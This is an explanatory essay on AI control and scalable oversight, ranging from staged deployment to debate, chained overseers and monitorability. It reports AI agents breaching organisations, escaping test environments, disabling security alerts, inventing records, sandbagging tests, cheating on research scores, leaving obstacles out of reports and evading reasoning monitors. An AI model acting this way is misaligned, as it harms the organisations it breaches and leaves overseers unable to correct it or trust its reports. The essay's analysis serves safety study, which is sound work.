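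Separating AIs has already proved difficult. METR's August 2026 review of the Hugging Face incident found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were nowhere near able to disempower humanity, but the kind of barrier that failed would have to hold against a more capable group.

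AIs could also disempower people without agreeing to, if enough of them sought power at about the same time. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster might give many systems an opportunity at once, or one AI's visible attempt might prompt others to join in the hope of sharing the gains. This is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage because cutting off communication between AIs would not be enough to prevent it.

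The last possibility is a long-term correlation advantage, where separate attempts spread over a long period would add up to disempowerment. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes in a different country six months later, people have six months to deal with the first, so this advantage is easier to prevent than the short-term kind. It would be more dangerous if people did let it arise, however, because the AIs would not have to act at about the same time.

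In three of Carlsmith's four cases, testing one model at a time could miss the danger, because a model that is harmless alone might still belong to a group that could take over. Setting a threshold for each model's abilities or limiting the release of each new model doesn't measure what the systems already in use could do together.

### A last try after many

One reply to the argument is that "first try" is the wrong description. The first general AI systems already exist, and they are far too weak to disempower humanity. If capability continues to rise in fairly small steps, developers will have made many attempts at alignment before any system becomes stronger than everyone else combined. They will have evidence from all of these attempts, and probably a great deal of help from AI in designing the next system.

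This is a fair correction to any account in which a superhuman AI appears without warning. Weaker systems may even try to seize power and fail, and people could learn a lot from catching them. But whether the earlier attempts are relevant matters more than whether we call the final one a first try or a last try. If it differs from all the others in the one respect that matters, it is still a first try in that respect.

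If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a standard statistical argument gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. This assumes that the next situation is drawn from the same range as the trials. If none of the trials gave the model a real opportunity to take over, the result puts no limit on how often it would take such an opportunity, and another million trials of the same kind would not help.

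The reply is therefore strongest for faults that appear at every level of ability, such as forgetting instructions during a long task, and weakest for faults that appear only when an AI has enough power to benefit from them.

### The mock dictator

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares gives the clearest example of the second kind of fault. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator, and first makes him mock dictator of his home town to see whether he abuses the position. Even if Bob behaves perfectly, the test is not a reliable guide to what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament, because the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job.

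A good enough theory of how Bob thinks might predict what he would do with real power. Researchers who understood an AI's reasoning in detail could try to make the same prediction about the AI, or simulate real power convincingly enough to see how it behaves. But they would be relying on their theory in conditions where nobody had tested it. Soares compares this with Newton's mechanics, which made extremely accurate predictions for a very long time but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

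The same comparison also supports the more hopeful conclusion that an imperfect theory can be good enough if the new task is close enough to the old ones. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit. Soares accepts this and recommends that the first high-stakes use of AI be as limited as possible. Staged deployment follows the same principle when its steps are small, although even a small increase in ability can give an AI an opportunity it did not have before.

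A reader of Soares's essay objected that engineers often can't solve a control problem until they build something capable enough to have it. The Wright brothers spent years improving gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, and worked out how to steer once their gliders flew well enough. This is a good argument for studying real systems, and nobody could have found the fault in OpenAI's long-running model by theory alone. But unlike a glider, Bob might behave better because someone is watching.

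OpenAI argues for incremental steps and continuous testing in *How we think about safety and alignment*, but describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

Working with weaker systems may also bring dangerous ones sooner. Soares expects most research that helps people direct an AI to make it more capable too. Researchers who looked inside a network and understood its mistakes could correct them, which would make it better at everything, including things they did not want it to do. He thinks the gains in capability would tend to come before the gains in direction. If he is right, each lesson from a weaker system would also leave less time to learn the next one.

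### Models that recognise a test

Bob knows that the town is testing him, and an AI model can also recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves. Researchers usually measure it by looking for mentions of a test in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. A test early in training may therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

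More recent percentages are much higher, but they come from different tests and so don't form one series. OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026) on 3 December 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), it says that each generation of models is better at noticing tests. Stronger models spot inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A setting that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next, so developers cannot simply reuse their tests as models improve.

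A study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November compared how six models behaved in a safety test, which checks whether a model respects warnings, and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They could not always tell the difference, but they did much better than chance.

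Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they decided it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick will ignore it, which would be the right response in the test it believes it is taking.

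This is evidence against the fear that every model behaves better when it is being tested. It is less reassuring about a future model with aims of its own, because such a model would benefit from working out what the testers want, and the models that did work it out scored much better. Hsu and Arnesen also warn that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

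Testers have some protection because models don't always recognise tests. Even the model that mentioned tests most often, of the six, did not mention one in about 16% of the test cases. If a model misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, testers might still catch it in some of those cases. But this protection disappears if a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already did this, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

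A model could also hide its abilities, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level biological tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, which could also explain the difference. If sandbagging became common, it would undermine the first step of staged deployment, because nobody could reliably tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

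Developers can respond by relying less on fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and real use, and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These methods found models using someone else's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. In one earlier case, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent also switched off security alerts because it took them to be messages. Few testers would have anticipated that situation, which is a good reason to monitor models in real use, although this finds failures only after they have happened.

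### How well the stages worked in 2026

In 2026, companies did sometimes stop work when they found problems. Besides pausing the long-running model, OpenAI halted many Astra workloads in August until they met a higher security standard, as it explained on 18 August. It also put its largest planned training run of the kind on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

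These decisions cost money and let rivals catch up, so they are evidence that a leading company will pause for safety even when no law requires it. However, the pauses lasted days or weeks, which is long enough to repair a computer system. They provide little evidence about whether companies would stop for long enough to solve a research problem.

The stages also missed serious failures. On 20 July, the day it described its successful limited release, OpenAI found that agents in a separate test had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July.

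Other discoveries took longer. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had intruded into an Australian government portal in June. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, though it may have known about the breaches earlier.

OpenAI responded much faster to another incident in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so OpenAI must have noticed and acted within about a day.

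| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Internet access during training | 20 September | About 20 September | About a day or less |

The delays became shorter, and by September OpenAI was watching its systems more closely. Until August, it had mainly monitored internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had left some other workloads unmonitored. But three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison is biased because it leaves out any September intrusion that is still undiscovered. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found through a broad review of what its models had been doing.

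OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. That would help greatly with the problem Wiener described, but only after someone has decided to give the order. It took a week to connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a faster shutdown would have made almost no difference there. Faster detection might have prevented most of the damage.

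The incidents can also support the case for practising on weaker systems. The agents broke into real organisations, people found out, and the companies changed their methods while they were still in charge. A more capable system might not have given them that chance. But several of these failures happened during testing or training, which are supposed to be safe because the model has not yet been released. If a model can escape its test environment, the first critical try could come before the developers think they have deployed anything.

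### Changes since October

OpenAI tightened security before it resumed training, and cut its training environments off from the live internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. During the exercise, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites and programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release an updated version until later. In October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

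OpenAI also began to ask for more evidence before each step. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and admits that each new level of capability makes it hard to reach. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. Once staff use the model with access to the internet and internal systems, it can no longer be isolated, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring.

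Outside experts are now checking some of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The other findings depend most on this last question, because a test that provokes no subversion is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden its reasons for behaving well.

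The arrangement has limits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months, OpenAI may have already replaced the models under review by the time a four-month review ends.

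ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed staged deployment for the whole industry. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They would also limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence until safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI said it would rather not build a superintelligence than risk losing control of the future. But someone would have to judge the evidence, and Soares doubts that regulators could tell sound safety arguments from unsound ones when nobody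 has a mature science of how these systems think.

OpenAI's first criterion for passing a threshold is that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough, and its recent models may be making that harder. According to the OpenAI safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI released the newer model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

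## Weaker overseers supervising stronger systems, singly and in chains

To monitor a system more capable than themselves, people must judge work they could not have done. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI that people already trust. Even if each overseer can handle only a small gap in ability, people might be able to supervise a much stronger system through nested oversight, a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

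### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it, as with mathematical proofs. But nobody can check a plan for running a hospital line by line against fixed rules, so researchers have looked for ways to make a stronger system's work easier to judge.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped judges who could not see the text they were asked about, but helped little or not at all when judges had all the information. Some of the early success therefore came from debaters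 supplying evidence that the judge lacked.

The other main idea of that period was weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model sometimes outperforms the weak one, because even imperfect labels can bring out abilities it already has.

Elasky and his colleagues tested debate with judges who could see the whole problem. One AI wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

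In all five pairings the stronger models were better at checking answers than at finding them, but debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one pairing where debate did not help. The judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, so advice had partly replaced checking. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and a computer can verify the answers to these programming tasks and puzzles, which isn't true of most important decisions.

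*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judges it did 6.3% better than debate, but with stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The result for weak judges is the relevant one for overseeing superhuman AI. However, two AIs with a shared aim could agree on a false answer, leaving the judge no disagreement to investigate.

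*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter form of consultancy. A person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of tests, each with a known upper limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If that limit is one half, a false answer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests, however persuasive the AI is. The limit must hold whatever happened in earlier tests, because the AI's replies can affect what the person asks next. Such tests exist for arithmetic, but nobody has a series of them for checking whether a new AI is trustworthy.

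A weak overseer can do well if the system cooperates. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an AI choose at each step whether to act or ask, while its overseer chose whether to trust it or intervene. In a small simulated world with patches of lava, the overseer knew nothing about the AI's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Once both had learned when to ask and when to intervene, the AI reached its goal without touching the lava. But the overseer could intervene only when the AI asked, so this arrangement gives no control over an AI that chooses not to ask.

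### Four games between overseers and stronger systems

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, an AI that tries to defeat its overseer. To find out how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows, they had language models play four games, with each model sometimes the overseer and sometimes the system under oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, because a model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving.

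They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes. They expected three phases. Below some minimum ability, a model can't really play the game and its rating stays flat. Above that, the rating rises in a straight line until extra ability stops helping:

- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
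- E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Here g is general ability, E is the rating in one role, and E₁ and E₂ are the lower and upper plateaus. The slope m is the number of points the rating gains per point of general ability.

Engels and his colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings roughly followed the three phases and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. An upper plateau helps a weaker overseer who can reach it, as a careful child can in tic-tac-toe.

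In the four oversight games, the pattern depended on the task.

| Game | The overseer's task | Change in ratings as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players discuss and vote to find the one hidden opponent among them | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the true answer | The overseer's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
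| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden malicious function | Both rise, the overseen side's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | The overseer's rises, the overseen side's is nearly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest result in the table but the smallest improvement over guessing, because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games. Engels and colleagues find Debate promising because more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. That could be very useful if it held for even more capable debaters.

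In Wargames, the overseer's rating rose with ability while the other side's hardly did, but the overseer started so far behind that it still had less than a one in ten chance of winning. A favourable slope is therefore not enough. The task must also favour the overseer from the start, and the overseer must keep that advantage as both sides improve.

The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so Engels and his colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed they would not level off. The estimates would be too pessimistic if the overseen side's line levelled off soon after the tested range, and too optimistic if the overseer's line did. They also assume a chain with the best number of links, although the experiments tested only single links.

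The games are much simpler than real oversight. The programs in Backdoor Code were short, while real software has many files that affect one another. The models also misbehaved because they were instructed to play a part, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to play Wargames. Engels and his colleagues acknowledge that models trained to act against their overseers would be more realistic. A system with its own aims might be more persistent than one playing a role, but a real overseer might have logs, special tools and the power to switch the system off.

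Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure too, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over an intelligent one. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often people would control a superhuman AI.

### How many links a chain should have

Nested oversight replaces one large gap in ability between overseer and system with several smaller ones. Suppose a trusted AI has to oversee a system 400 points above it in general ability. In a two-step chain, it first checks an intermediate system 200 points above it. If the check succeeds, people trust the intermediate system and use it to check the final one.

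When both slopes are 1, the chance that a chain of n links succeeds is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where D is the total gap in general ability and A is the overseer's advantage in rating points over an equally capable opponent. The overseer at each link is D/n points weaker than the system it checks, but the task gives A points back. The outer exponent is there because every link has to succeed.

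If the task favours neither side, A is 0, and one link across 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two links of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time individually but only 5.8% of the time together, so the chain does worse than the single link. Even with a tiny gap at each link, the overseer would win only about half the time, so each extra link would roughly halve the chance of overall success.

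If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, a single link succeeds 50% of the time, because the advantage cancels the gap. With two links, each overseer has a net advantage of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With three links, the chain's success rate falls to 56%, because narrowing each gap further no longer makes up for adding another check that can fail.

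A chain can extend an overseer's advantage over a larger gap, but it helps only if the task already favours the overseer. For a gap of 400 points, two links beat one only if this advantage exceeds about 174 points. For larger gaps, the necessary advantage is smaller and a chain can help much more. If the gap is 800 points and the advantage is 400, one link succeeds 9% of the time. The best chain, which has four links, raises this to 33%, but still fails about twice as often as it succeeds.

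In practice, which side has the advantage may change along the chain. In Backdoor Code, the overseer had the advantage at low levels of ability, but the rating of the system it oversaw rose faster. Two links were therefore best for a middle range of gaps, and a single link was best for larger ones. This suggests that a chain would be least useful for the largest gaps, where people would most need the help.

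The formula also treats the links as independent. If two links each succeed 76% of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, depending on whether they tend to fail on the same occasions. A more serious problem is that people may not notice a failure. If a system passes the first check by deceiving its overseer, people will trust it to carry out the second, and the chain will appear to have worked.

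### Keeping control year after year

One successful chain is not lasting control, because developers will keep building new systems. Engels and his colleagues consider what happens if people face a similar test again and again, and failing any one of them means losing control permanently. If p is the chance of failure at each test and τ is the time between tests, the chance of still having control after time t is

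P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

They call p the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The control half-life, the time after which people have a 50% chance of still being in control, is

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If the risk of losing control is 10% a year, the half-life of control is about 6.6 years. At 1% a year, it is about 69 years. American regulators require the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the same risk of losing control would give a half-life of nearly 7,000 years. Taking the risk less often also lengthens the half-life, to about 33 years for a 10% risk every five years.

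These numbers hold only if the risk stays the same every year. If it started at 1% and doubled every year as AI improved, the chance that people had lost control would pass 50% in the sixth year, rather than after 69 years at a constant 1%. If it started at 10% and halved every year, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping control for ever. The risk in any one year therefore matters less than whether safety methods improve faster than the systems they are meant to control.

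The tests are probably not independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people have a sound method with no risk, and a 50% chance of a bad one with a 20% risk every year. The risk in the first year is 10%, as before. After 20 years, people would have a 51% chance of still being in control, compared with 12% if the risk were an independent 10% every year. In this example, each safe year is evidence that the method is sound. That evidence would be much weaker if an AI were behaving well while waiting for a better opportunity.

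### AI systems that do alignment research

In a chain of overseers, somebody has to make each new system trustworthy as well as check it. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI could do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with weak-to-strong training in which the teacher and the stronger student were both small models. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic scored each method from 0, if the student did no better than its teacher, to 1, if the student reached its full ability.

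Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reports that the gain did not carry over to a production model.

In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and saw its score. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

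The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In real research, though, being able to make 150 attempts easily is an advantage.

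In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to help align an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its score on that same kind of audit, so 65% may overstate how well its method would work elsewhere. The two models were also very close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap one-eighth the size of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The result is encouraging for one small step between models, but the experiment did not test a long chain of such steps.

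The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed suspected cheating, so it could have missed some of its own tricks, and the true rate may be higher.

All ten faults already had tests, so the AI could see when it was succeeding. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about questions that have no such test, such as whether good behaviour in experiments means that a new model is safe to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that research done by AI could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work.

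Their main reason is that developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. Training removes the kinds of error that reviewers catch and leaves the kinds they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. Because copies of a model share the same training, they may all make the same mistake. If ten independent checks each missed a fault 20% of the time, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times, but if they shared the same blind spot, all ten would miss it 20% of the time.

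Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such mistakes too. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because they can try again. If people wrongly judge an AI safe, they might not get that chance, so the number of research hours AI can supply is a poor measure of how much safer the next system will be.

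### Human judges and persuasive AI

In many oversight schemes, a person makes the final decision after hearing an AI's arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change people's minds, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI or a human persuader.

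AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching that let them practise against the AI reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI persuaded them to give more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

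When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This agrees with the chess results, where extra time helped people more than a larger handicap did. Overseers could require short answers and take their time over them, although a short answer may leave out what they most need to know.

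The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The persuasive effect of a conversation with AI faded from 12.9 points just afterward to 1.9 points between five and ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it doesn't help if an overseer approves a dangerous system before the effect fades.

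The study is only indirect evidence about oversight, because participants gave opinions on policy instead of looking for errors. They also heard only one side, so the study is stronger evidence against consultancy than against debate, where an equally persuasive AI would argue for the other answer. It also gives overseers a good reason to rely on tests with definite results instead of on whether an explanation convinces them.

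### Reading a model's reasoning

A weak overseer can gain a large advantage by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, because noticing a written plan to break a rule takes much less ability than inferring it from a long series of actions. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning lets an overseer detect misbehaviour.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* describes two ways OpenAI tested this. In one, testers did not try to influence how the model behaved towards its monitors, and in the other they gave it a reason to evade them. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved.

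*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models like Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, though it says most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

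These findings are compatible, because a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. The lower rate of violations may matter more to today's users, but the loss of monitorability is more worrying for control of a superhuman AI, because control has to work even when the system's behaviour gets worse. In the model of Engels and his colleagues, this loss would reduce the overseer's advantage, which is needed before a chain can help.

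The trend could continue for commercial reasons. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.
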